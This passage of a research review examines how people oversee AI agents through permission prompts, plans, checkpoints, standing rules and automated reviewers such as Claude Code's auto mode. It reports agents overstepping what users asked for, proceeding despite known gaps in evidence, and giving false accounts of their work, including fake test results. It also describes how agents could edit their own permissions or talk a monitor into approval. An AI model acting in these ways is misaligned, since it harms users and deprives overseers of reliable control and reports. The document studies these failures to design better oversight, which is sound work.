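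The evidence for extra caution is stronger than for better judgement. If we treat every decision as independent, the 95% interval is about 0.3 to 0.8 for the fall in c and about zero to 1.1 for the total rise in d′. The real intervals are probably wider, because each volunteer made 12 decisions and a trusting person tends to be trusting throughout.

Pooling also hides differences between people. If half the group approved nearly everything and the other half denied nearly everything, their pooled results would look like those of 20 moderate reviewers with poor judgement. These values therefore describe the group only roughly, and a typical member may have discriminated better than the pooled d′ suggests.

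Suppose people behaved the same way at work, where perhaps 10 requests in 1,000 are harmful. With the short description, reviewers would approve five or six of the 10 harmful requests and deny about 82 harmless ones. With the consequence screen, they would approve two or three harmful requests and deny about 140 harmless ones. At the median times, reviewing all 1,000 requests would take a little over nine hours with the consequence screen, compared with four and a half with the short description.

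The fuller screen would thus stop about three more harmful actions, but it would add nearly five hours and 58 wrong denials. That tradeoff is worthwhile if the actions are bank transfers, but not if they are edits to a scratch file. The estimate is also probably optimistic, because people become less attentive during a long run of harmless prompts.

### When a clearer account makes people too sure

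Every consequence statement the volunteers saw was correct. In real use the monitor would have to infer the consequences, and in the researchers' tests it missed 7 of 120 violations and returned "unknown" for another 6. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could produce the automation bias the screen is meant to prevent, and they call for a study that deliberately shows people wrong summaries.

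*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three closely related studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays a trace, which is a record of its plan, actions and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the last two, participants checked finished answers, so the results apply to prompts only indirectly, but both tasks involve extracting one important fact from a long record.

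In the first study, participants ran tasks with the ordinary trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common cause, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Participants noticed the estimate in three of those attempts but still didn't arrive at the right answer.

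The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a "citation" summary linked short pieces of text to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. However, each format was used with different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect how hard the tasks were.

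Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. They had checked that the agent visited sensible websites in a sensible order, which didn't tell them whether it had read the right number off the page. An overview of the steps can encourage this mistake, but participants felt lost when a summary left the steps out.

In the last study, the researchers tested a new design that linked a specification to the full trace. Each participant used both this design and the ordinary display. Accuracy was 77% with the new design and 73% with the old, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a study this small. People who correctly spotted an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new design, compared with 271 with the old. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new design, at 4.8 on a seven-point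 scale compared with 3.6. The interval for that difference only just excludes zero.

A likely cause is the green tick beside each requirement. The researchers added the ticks based on the agent's own trace, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. They suggest this explanation but didn't test it. One participant said the system seemed completely confident in its ticks.

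The volunteers in the invoice experiment didn't become overconfident in this way. Their confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the consequence screen than with the log. This could be because the consequence statements were all true, or because they left the verdict to the reviewer, whereas a tick gives one. An experiment that separately varied whether the statements were true and whether they gave a verdict would show which matters.

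### Descriptions written by the agent

The agent's record in the aquarium task did contain the estimate, but sometimes the record is wrong. One participant in the first study ordered a pizza with side dishes through Magentic-UI. The participant believed the log, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart in the browser contained two.

The 290 file reports include more serious cases. Among those that recorded how the agent reacted to the damage, 68% said it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 11%, it gave a false account, such as fake test results. These are mostly reports of failures, so the percentages don't apply to agents' descriptions in general. They do show that an agent's description can be unreliable after it has caused damage, when a reviewer most needs an accurate one.

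For this reason, the recorder behind the consequence screen stores the calls the agent made and their observed effects, and never reads the agent's account of its own actions. This works well for files and recipients, but it doesn't show the agent's reason for sending a file.

Raw records can also be hard to read, so some systems use a model to explain them in plain language. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), users can press a key on some of Claude Code's prompts to get an explanation of the command and its risk before it runs. This could help with a script like the one from Codex. But users have to be suspicious enough to press the key, and the explanation could be wrong. Showing the explanation next to the raw record is probably the most dependable arrangement, because an attentive reader can then notice any mismatch between them.

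### Whether the task needs the action

A reviewer can know what an agent is requesting and still misjudge whether the task requires it. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant. Participants selected the data they thought it would need for tasks such as booking travel. In 20 further questions, they decided which data to share with the assistant's tools. Five of these questions included data the task didn't need, and all 20 carried a warning that the agent or its tools might collect incorrect or unnecessary data.

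The table shows how often people shared an item, depending on whether the task needed it and whether they believed it did.

| | Believed necessary | Believed unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Actually necessary | 88.9% | 67.1% |
| Actually unnecessary | 78.4% | 37.6% |

Despite the warning, people shared nearly four in five of the items they wrongly believed were necessary and more than a third of those they correctly recognised as unnecessary. The warning didn't specify which request might be excessive, so it couldn't correct a mistaken belief about a particular item. We can't say how much it helped, because everyone in the study saw it.

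People seem to have relied partly on how sensitive an item sounded. They withheld their social security number about 46% of the time when the task needed it. They overshared the name of an online workspace, which sounds harmless, about 89% of the time. Sensitivity is a reasonable guide to how much damage a leak could do, but not to whether the agent is asking for too much.

The scenarios were imaginary, so no participant's own data was at risk. The researchers had also asked about privacy at the start to make people more careful, so oversharing in ordinary use might be worse. But the researchers decided what each tool needed, and a participant who disagreed wasn't necessarily careless.

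### Stated reasons and other wording

The obvious remedy is to include a reason, such as "the airline needs your date of birth to issue the ticket". Researchers have tested reasons mostly on phones, where an app can explain why it needs access to the camera or the user's location. In *Explanation Beats Context* (2021), Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues had 473 people use mock-ups of 30 apps. The apps requested a permission either at launch or when it was needed, with or without a reason. People granted more requests when they saw a reason, and they felt better about their decisions. The effect was stronger for requests made at launch, when people had less context.

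Phrasing alone can also affect how people respond to a permission request. In an experiment with 960 people, *The Power of Words* (Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel, 2025) compared different phrasings of the reasons apps give for requesting permissions. One stated only that the app needed the camera "to work correctly", while another explained that the app couldn't scan documents without the camera and promised that no personal data would leave the phone. With the longer version, people granted access more often and felt better informed, more satisfied and more in control.

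Both experiments measured how often people granted access and how they felt about it, so neither result shows that people made better decisions. A persuasive reason could raise both figures whether or not the app deserved the permission. A reason improves judgement only if it raises the approval rate for legitimate requests more than the rate for unsafe ones. If it raises both rates equally, it only makes people more willing to approve requests in general. The promise about personal data could have this effect, because a dishonest app could display it as easily as an honest one.

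Some developers misuse this freedom. *SCOPE* (2026), a study of permission explanations in mobile apps, cites research on the alerts iPhone apps use to ask permission to track people. Some of the alerts used vague or misleading language, or offered incentives, and left users confused about what they were allowing. An agent may have no motive to mislead users, but its reasons still deserve caution because it can misread the task. It could then describe the 412 messages as old newsletters, making a bad deletion look sensible.

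Adding a warning instead of a reason may not help much either. Benton, Camp and Garg found in *Studying the Effectiveness of Android Application Permissions Requests* that permission requests were ineffective even with an extra text warning. The number of times other people had downloaded an app strongly affected whether participants installed it, so they apparently trusted other users' choices more than the prompt.

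Published experiments that change only the wording of an AI agent's permission prompt and then measure people's decisions are very hard to find, whether they test framing, stated reasons, button labels or defaults. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the researchers deliberately described each action without recommending approval. This made their comparison of permission setups fairer, but the study can't show how a recommendation would have affected people's decisions.

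*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested AI agents that answer phone permission pop-ups on a user's behalf. When instructed to work through whether the task strictly required each permission, the agents granted almost no unnecessary permissions, but they also granted substantially fewer legitimate ones. A prompt that asked people the same question might have the same drawback, though people could easily respond differently from models.

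Button labels should be tested separately because they can change what a person is agreeing to. The Codex prompt for replacing one word included the option "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". The command `sed -i` edits files in place, so a user who wanted to fix one word could end up pre-approving edits to other files. On cookie banners, people strongly favour whichever option is easiest to reach. If the same is true of permission prompts, designers should be particularly careful about making the broadest permission the easiest to choose.

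### Whether the user can undo it

Salerno and colleagues suggest that a prompt should also state whether and how the user can roll the action back, because they found that practitioners think about recovery when they decide. They recommend a stronger warning or an extra confirmation for irreversible actions. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* lists five questions that users should ask before approving anything they didn't write: whether the action can be reversed, what exactly the command touches, whether it relies on a broad wildcard, whether it could expose a password, and whether a read-only command would do instead.

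A user who answers 50 prompts in a morning won't ask five questions about each one. The harness could supply some of the answers. It can often check whether a file has a backup or whether a mail service keeps deleted messages, but it can't check an agent's stated reason for an action.

Evidence is lacking on reversibility labels in agent prompts, as it is on other wording. A label could help people concentrate on the few permanent actions. It could also make them careless about actions marked as reversible, which may be hard or impossible to undo. Among the file reports that recorded whether recovery was possible, 31% described an easy recovery, 29% described one that took substantial effort, and 40% described permanent loss of some or all of the data.

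Recovery also depends on noticing the damage in time. Where the reports included what users knew, 83% noticed immediately, 10% found out later and 8% remained unaware. If a deleted receipt stays in the bin for 30 days, a user who first looks for it at tax time, three months later, can't recover it. A useful label would therefore include the deadline, such as "You can restore these messages until 6 November."

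## When an agent should stop and ask

An agent also has more reason to ask first when the user can't undo the action. If deleted mail stays in the bin for a month, the agent could delete the newsletters and then tell the user. If deletion is permanent, the user can't reverse it after reading the agent's report. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls such a report notification rather than control.

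Designers can have an agent ask at five different moments. In the inbox task, they would look like this:

| When the agent asks | What the user reviews | What the user could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before every action | Each search, label and deletion | The one deletion that matters among dozens of routine requests |
| Before risky actions | Only the deletion | Anything the harness wrongly treats as safe |
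| Once, for the whole plan | "Delete automated mail older than six months" | The 38 receipts, which the agent hasn't found yet |
| At checkpoints | The work so far, perhaps after every 100 messages | Permanent damage since the last checkpoint |
| At the end | The finished inbox and a summary | Errors buried in a long record |

Someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong argument in a tool call, because the agent hasn't written the call yet. So a designer may need to have the agent stop and ask more than once. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports on interviews with 17 developers, who oversaw their agents before the work started, during planning, while the agent ran and afterwards. These developers delegated fairly small tasks, which made the results easier to check and watching the agent optional. They might need to watch the agent on a task that runs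 all day.

### Weighing the interruption against the loss

Suppose an action has a probability p of being harmful and would then cost the user L. If the agent doesn't ask, the expected loss is p·L. If it does ask, the reviewer catches a harmful action with probability h, so the expected loss falls by h·p·L. But the interruption costs c, and with probability f the reviewer denies a harmless action and loses its benefit, B. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

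h·p·L > c + (1 − p)·f·B

In signal detection terms, h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate. This kind of reasoning is older than today's agents. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) credits Horvitz with using expected utility to decide whether software should invoke a service.

Suppose an action has a 1% chance of causing a $500 loss, an interruption costs 30 cents, and the reviewer never denies a harmless action. At $66 an hour, 30 cents covers about 16 seconds of a person's time, roughly as long as volunteers spent on the conventional prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues.

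If the reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions, asking saves an expected $4.50 (0.9 × 0.01 × $500), which is well worth the interruption. If the reviewer catches 5%, asking saves only 25 cents and isn't worth it, because the break-even point is 6%. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so asking them would have been worthwhile early on but not by the later prompts.

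Wrong denials can cost more than the interruption. If the reviewer denies 3% of harmless actions and each denial wastes $20 of work, the cost of asking rises by 59 cents, and the break-even point rises to about 18%. A denial costs less if the agent finds another way to do the job.

The rule treats each prompt separately, but an extra prompt can lower h for later prompts. Suppose the testers' decline from 17% to 5% was real and followed a straight line over 50 prompts. Each prompt would then lower h by 0.24 percentage points. If 20 more prompts follow, each about an action with an expected loss of $5, one extra prompt adds 24 cents of expected harm, which brings its full cost to 54 cents.

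When h is 17%, a prompt about an action with a 0.5% chance of causing a $500 loss saves 42.5 cents on average. That is more than the 30-cent cost of the interruption, but less than the full cost, which includes the user paying less attention to the next prompt. A prompt that looks worthwhile by itself can therefore leave the user worse off. The size of the drop in attention is a guess, since nobody has measured it.

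Designers rarely know p for a particular action, and some losses, such as a leaked medical record, are hard to quantify. Designers therefore usually have to rely on rough signs of risk.

### Asking only about risky actions

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that an agent ask for confirmation when its next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside its ordinary scope. An irreversible action has a larger L, while ambiguity and unusual scope suggest a larger p.

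*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing that asks on this basis. By default, its agents can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without a prompt. They always need approval to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, because otherwise an agent could edit its own configuration file and change its permissions. They also need approval to submit a workflow, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands.

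A file's location is only a rough guide to how much damage an edit could do. The agent could overwrite a month of measurements in the data folder without asking, while a harmless note saved elsewhere would trigger a prompt. Reading isn't always safe either, because the user can't undo the exposure of a password. Still, the system keeps most routine work free of prompts, which should help people pay attention to the remaining ones.

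### Approving a plan

A plan can replace many separate prompts, and the user sees it before the agent has done any damage. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four oversight strategies with 48 participants on live websites. The strategies, some of which relied on a plan, differed in how they structured delegation and how closely they engaged the user.

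The plan-based strategies reduced how often agents took problematic actions, but they did not as reliably help participants correct those actions once they were visible.

In terms of the rule, planning seems to have lowered p more than it raised h. A modest reduction in p can do more good than a prompt when reviewers miss most harmful actions. In the $500 example, a plan that halved the chance of harm (a hypothetical figure) would save $2.50 per action. A prompt would save 68 cents if reviewers caught 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did.

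A plan could reduce problematic actions by letting the user correct a misunderstanding before work starts. The agent could also behave better simply because it has a plan to follow, in which case the user's approval might add little. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by having some agents follow plans that nobody had reviewed.

Chen and colleagues' interviews and comments from participants suggest that intervening remained difficult because participants who had the controls still had to recognise, while the agent was working, that a risky moment needed their judgement. No strategy was best on every subjective measure. The strategies differed most clearly in trust, and those differences depended on the context.

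Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more often.

Plans may also need changing more often than individual actions. Suppose users object to 3% of individual actions, and a plan contains 16 actions. If the objections are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. Users could therefore produce both of Anthropic's figures without reading plans any more carefully than prompts. They may also reject a plan only because they prefer a different approach, which is weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous step. A better test would be to plant the same harmful action in some plans and some permission prompts, then compare how often people catch it.

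Even a carefully reviewed plan covers only what the agent expects to do. In the invoice example, the agent came across the hidden instructions midway through the task, when a user who had approved the plan would already have turned to something else.

### Checkpoints within a task

Checkpoints let the user catch problems like this before the task is finished. Zhou and colleagues studied when to schedule them. They first had eight people supervise three existing agents on five tasks. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the work. One also said that checking every step would be no better than doing the task personally.

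When the result was wrong, the participants usually confirmed the error, went through the steps from the beginning to find the cause, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid everything from the faulty step onwards. The record could mislead them. In one travel task, the agent's log gave the start date as 4 July, while the screenshot showed 9 July.

Zhou and colleagues built a model that chooses checkpoints to minimise the total time this routine takes. Each step has some chance of being correct, and after one error, the model treats every later step as wrong until somebody fixes it. If the user has verified step i and the next check comes after step j, the expected time to finish is

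T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose × (m − i) + correct + redo × (j − m + 1) + V(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m between i + 1 and j. The words stand for the time each activity takes, with diagnosis and redoing measured per step, and V(k) is the shortest expected time to finish once the user has verified step k. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the task and finds the best next checkpoint for every possible starting point. (The full model also lets times and error rates differ between steps.)

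Suppose an agent adds eight items to a shopping cart, each taking 20 seconds, and gets the second one wrong. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. If the user also checks after step four, the agent redoes only three steps, which takes 60 seconds. If the mistake is in step seven, the agent redoes two steps either way, so the earlier check saves only some of the time spent finding the mistake.

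In simulations of a 16-step image-editing task, the algorithm placed a check after nearly every step when the agent got at most 70% of steps right. When the agent got 99% right, the algorithm left only the check at the end. When a few steps were less reliable than the rest, it clustered the checks around them.

In the main experiment, 48 people from a university community supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images or played the cooking game Overcooked. They did each type of task once with scheduled checkpoints and once with only a final check, and a planted error came at the same point both times. Tasks took an average of 228.9 seconds with checkpoints and 264.7 seconds with only the final check.

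| Trials | Change in time with checkpoints |
|---|---|
| All | −13.5% |
| Shopping | −17.4% |
| Image editing | −7.5% |
| Overcooked | −15.6% |
| Early error | about −29% |
| Error in the middle | about −2% |
| Late error | +4.5% |

Participants confirmed more often with checkpoints, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to consider. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred the checkpoints, seven preferred a single check at the end, and 77% disagreed that the checkpoints disrupted their work.

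The time saving probably overstates the benefit in ordinary use. The paired trials all contained an error, and checkpoints can only add time when there isn't one. At the accuracy rates the researchers assumed, the agent would complete about a third of tasks without a mistake. The benefit would be even smaller with more reliable agents. The experiment also compared checkpoints only with a single check at the end, so it doesn't show whether checkpoints work better than prompts before risky actions.

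A schedule that saves time may not prevent harm. In the model, the user always recognises an error at a checkpoint and the agent can redo the work. But in the study with eight people, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials, and redoing a step can't retrieve a sent email. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent appears to be.

People's intuitions about when to check an agent's work could also cause problems. Participants expected fewer confirmations for tasks they considered easy, such as shopping, even though agents often failed at them. A schedule based on actual error rates would interrupt these users most often during tasks they thought needed little checking.

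### Learning when a person wants to be asked

One of Zhou's participants compared the agent to a new employee, who should show intermediate work until the manager has seen several tasks done correctly. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) built a coding agent that works somewhat like this. They first surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven wanted to be asked at important milestones, and two others wanted to be asked only when something risky or unexpected happened.

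Hedwig uses a statistical model, a logistic regression with 13 inputs, to decide whether to ask. The inputs include the size of a change, its relevance to security, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar changes. Depending on the score, Hedwig does one of three things:

- It runs the action silently and lists it in the summary at the end of the session.
- It runs the action and shows a one-line notice.
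- It stops and asks the developer.

The model updates after every decision. For example, Hedwig becomes less likely to ask about a minor file after five approvals of changes to it, and more likely to ask about an important file after three denials. Developers can set strict limits that the learned score can't override and withdraw permissions that Hedwig has inferred.

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on 11 file changes, using made-up decision histories for a cautious and a permissive developer. For the cautious developer, another AI model judged that four changes needed a check. Hedwig asked about those four and two others. Claude Code, given the same preferences as written rules, asked about two of the four and no others. The permissive developer needed no checks, but Hedwig asked four times and Claude Code never did. This shows that Hedwig can adapt to a history, but not that real developers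 would make better decisions with it.

The main difficulty is that repeated approvals are as ambiguous here as in Claude Code's usage data. Hedwig treats them as a sign that p is low, but they may instead mean that h is low because the developer has stopped reading.

In the test, Hedwig treated an approval rate of 90% or more as a sign that the developer wanted fewer checks. Claude Code users approve more than 90% of prompts on average, so Hedwig would probably apply the same rule to many of them, whether or not they read the prompts. Hedwig also records how carefully developers review changes, which could help it distinguish trust from fatigue, but the test didn't examine this.

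In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) collected more deliberate judgements. Fifteen people played shoppers who had given an agent permission to pay. For each product or hotel, they chose whether the agent should buy it automatically, confirm first or not buy it. The researchers created 270 cases by varying the evidence about the product, whether the purchase was returnable, the price, the urgency and how well the item suited the shopper.

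People who liked an item did not always want the agent to buy it without asking. In the most favourable cases, the item suited the shopper, the evidence was complete, the price was normal and returns were possible, but 37 of 63 responses still withheld permission for an automatic purchase. Of those 37, 33 asked for confirmation first. This may overstate how often people want to be asked, because participants never had to answer the prompts they requested.

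The 16 AI models the researchers tested were often less cautious, especially when their instructions encouraged them to buy. In 60% of the purchases they made on weak evidence, the models had recorded that the evidence was missing or conflicting. This suggests that an agent can identify a problem and still proceed without asking.

The researchers then had a separate model check each proposed purchase and request confirmation if the product information didn't resolve the shopper's concern. Under the most permissive instructions, this check stopped every automatic purchase based on weak evidence. It required 181 confirmations, compared with 657 if the agents had asked before every purchase. But the researchers had created the gaps in the evidence, and the checking model looked for that kind of gap, so real shopping pages might be much harder to judge.

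People also disagreed about when an agent should be allowed to buy something without asking. Agreement between them was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple statistical model trained on 30 to 40 of a person's answers predicted whether that person would allow an automatic purchase in new cases with a median accuracy of 79%. But for the one participant who judged every case, a model trained on answers about clothing did poorly at predicting answers about hotels, and vice versa.

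An agent might therefore have to ask dozens of questions in each area before it learned when to stop asking, and users would have to answer them thoughtfully. Participants in this study were there to make these judgements, but a shopper interrupted for the thirtieth time might approve a purchase just to get it over with, which would teach the agent to buy more freely.

### Choices that replace a prompt

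A designer can sometimes get the user's permission without a separate prompt. Chromium's *You Probably Don't Need a Permission Prompt*, a guide for designers of browser features, recommends building permission into something the user would do anyway. For example, when a website needs a file, the browser can open a file picker and give the site access only to the document the user chooses.

Asking through a file picker interrupts the user less, since choosing the file is already part of the task. It probably improves the decision too, because the user thinks about which file to share instead of a technical request for file access. Where a picker isn't suitable, Chromium suggests narrower permissions, such as one-time access or an approximate location.

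An agent could use the same approach. It could have the user select the tax folder instead of asking for access to every document. Before tidying the inbox, it could list the senders and let the user tick those whose mail it may delete. The user might then notice the shop that sends receipts and leave it unticked.

Chromium's guidance is about websites, so applying it to agents is an inference. A picker also works only when the user can identify what the agent will need. If the agent discovers halfway through a task that it needs another folder, it still has to ask.

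The Chromium project considers a prompt reasonable when users can judge whether the access is useful, understand how somebody could abuse it, and see clearly that it is in use. Camera access in a video call meets all three conditions. An agent's request to run `python3 setup.py` would often fail the first two, because the user may not know what the script does or why the task needs it.

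## Standing rules and automated policy checks

A standing rule, such as "always allow searches" or "never delete mail", settles many requests in advance, whereas a file picker settles one request as it comes up. The harness must match each tool call to the right rule. Few people write rules for everything an agent might do, so some products pass calls that no rule covers to an automated reviewer.

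In a harness that has both, the request to delete 412 messages would go through three steps:

1. The harness compares the tool call with the user's rules. An "allow" rule lets the deletion run, a "never" rule blocks it, and an "ask" rule sends it to the user.
2. If no rule applies, the automated reviewer receives the call and some context, such as the instruction to keep anything needed for the tax return. It judges whether the deletion is safe and authorised.
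3. The harness runs the deletion, blocks it and gives the agent a reason, or holds it and sends the user a message.

Unlike a user who approves every action, one who gets a message at the end of this process sees a request that software has already singled out. Dozens of searches may have run before it without the user seeing them. That could make the user more suspicious or make the request feel half approved.

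A user's "never" rule may not stop every action it is meant to cover, because the software enforcing it can misjudge what a tool does. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan built a program that reads a tool's name, description and input format to judge whether it can take actions such as deleting, spending or sending. With a simulated "never" rule for each type of action, the program missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% of those it should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user lowered the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools among the 120 tested, so everyday error rates may be lower.

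### What current products offer

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent systems deployed as of April 2026. Of these, 16 let people set boundaries, such as which folders an agent may enter; 15 ask for approval while the agent runs; and 14 accept written rules. They found no system in which a model checks actions against the user's intent, and concluded that no deployed system trusts a model alone to decide whether an action is safe. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic had described in March and which relies on this kind of check.

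The survey also found that the easiest rules to write are often the weakest. Ordinary users mostly write instructions in plain language and trust the agent to follow them. Separate software enforces stricter rules, but writing those rules takes technical skill. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it start deleting messages from her real inbox.

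Rules also tend to get broader. Each click on "always allow" adds a permission, and Wang and colleagues found only two systems that supported narrowing them. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run freely, which in practice permits almost anything.

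*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, mostly from academic papers. Twelve tried to reduce the user's work, 11 expressed rules in a mathematically precise form, and 12 enforced them without relying on a model's judgement. None did all three, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

They also tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026:

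| Agent | How it handled permissions | What the user couldn't do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Switch off automatic approvals under "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork | Prompts for access to folders | Withdraw access from an old session within the app |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | A prompt for every action that needed permission | Approve actions in advance |
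| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permission settings for its remote browser | Allow or deny individual actions |
| Codex | Prompts by default, with an optional automated reviewer | Turn the reviewer on for some tools only |

The case most relevant to oversight is the Claude chatbot, which created an email draft without asking even though "Needs approval" was selected. According to the browser's log, the software had marked the action as not requiring approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user with that setting who saw no prompt would reasonably assume that the agent hadn't used the tool.

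### People who wrote their own rules

Yan ran an experiment to test whether standing rules protect ordinary users better than prompts do. On 4 and 5 August 2026, people in the United States who worked outside the software industry (113 after exclusions) supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the assigned tasks, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

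One group approved or denied every action. A second group had an automated reviewer, which let eight actions run and sent ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones. The third group first set "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

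| | Approval of every action | Automated reviewer | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | about 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Approval rate for overreach that reached a prompt | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The group with the most say in advance had the weakest protection. The other two groups weren't better protected because they blocked everything, since necessary actions nearly always went ahead in all three groups. People felt similarly in control whichever design they used.

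Participants mostly used their rules to postpone decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreaching actions the group faced, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules sent 199 back to the participants, who approved 133 of them.

Some of those "ask" rules were sensible. A person who wants the assistant to book a taxi but not buy a lounge pass can't express that with one rule about spending. But every attempt to access private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without stopping any necessary action. Still, 23 of 35 people chose "ask" for private information. They didn't know which requests were coming, so keeping their options open probably seemed prudent.

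After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than full approval (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). The comparison with automated review is less certain, because only the difference from full approval remained statistically significant after correction for testing several hypotheses.

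Assignment wasn't fully random either. The rules group was initially small, so Yan recruited more people directly into it. Among the original 94 participants, the gaps were slightly larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, which suggests that the extra recruits didn't create the result. But those participants were split 34, 44 and 16. If each design was equally likely to be assigned, chance would produce a split this uneven only about once in 600 studies. More people may have abandoned the rules version, which had an extra setup step, and those who stayed could have been more agreeable than average.

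### Why people approved what they had asked to see

The approval rate is higher partly because people who chose "never" had already blocked some of the requests they were most likely to deny, so those requests didn't reach a prompt. Of all 245 overreaching actions, including those blocked this way, 148 (60.4%) went ahead. That is still 20 points above the approval rate in the group that saw every request, so this kind of selection accounts for only about six of the 26 points between the groups.

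Approval fatigue would predict the opposite result, because the rules group answered fewer prompts than the group that approved every action. Another possible explanation is that standing rules removed some of the obviously harmless requests, which might make a strange one easier to spot by contrast. But the automated reviewer removed even more of them, and its users approved less overreach. Only three of its 10 prompts were for necessary actions, compared with about five of 11 in the rules group.

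Setting a rule may instead make later requests seem already vetted. Someone who has chosen "ask me before spending money" gets a prompt about spending money, sees that the system is working as instructed, and relaxes. The rules group had the highest approval rate for all seven actions, which fits this idea. Before the task, all participants judged two examples of each kind of action. In the rules group, 56 of the overreaching prompts matched an example the participant had said should never happen, and participants approved 24 of them.

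A simpler explanation that would also fit the results is that the rules drew attention to the wrong question. People with a spending rule may consider whether $25 is an acceptable price and overlook that they never asked for a lounge pass. Yan didn't collect people's reasons, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A follow-up could give some participants rules written by somebody else. If approvals stayed high in that group, people writing the rules themselves would be an unlikely cause.

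Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems keep what an agent may do separate from what the user asked for. In Yan's experiment, an "ask" prompt could do this by stating that the lounge pass wasn't part of the assigned task. Yan suggests that the system learn narrower rules from the user's repeated decisions, such as allowing messages to a familiar recipient while continuing to ask about new ones. The user would confirm each rule before it took effect.

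### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode leaves fewer of these decisions to the user. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, it is the built-in default on every plan from version 2.1.283 onward. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

An action can take one of three routes:

- Tools that only read or search run immediately, as do actions covered by the user's narrower "allow" rules. Auto mode temporarily ignores rules broad enough to permit almost any command.
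- Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because developers can usually inspect and reverse them through version control.
- Everything else goes to the automated reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. If the result is to block, it reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, which removes most false alarms. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise deleting branches from a shared server, because the user may have meant only the local copies.

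The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic withholds these because an agent could talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved an action. The harness also removes tool results, since a web page or file could contain hostile instructions. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer was worse at catching overreach when it also saw both the explanations and the tool results. It caught the most overreach when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

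Because of this choice, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. A person could check by opening the full record.

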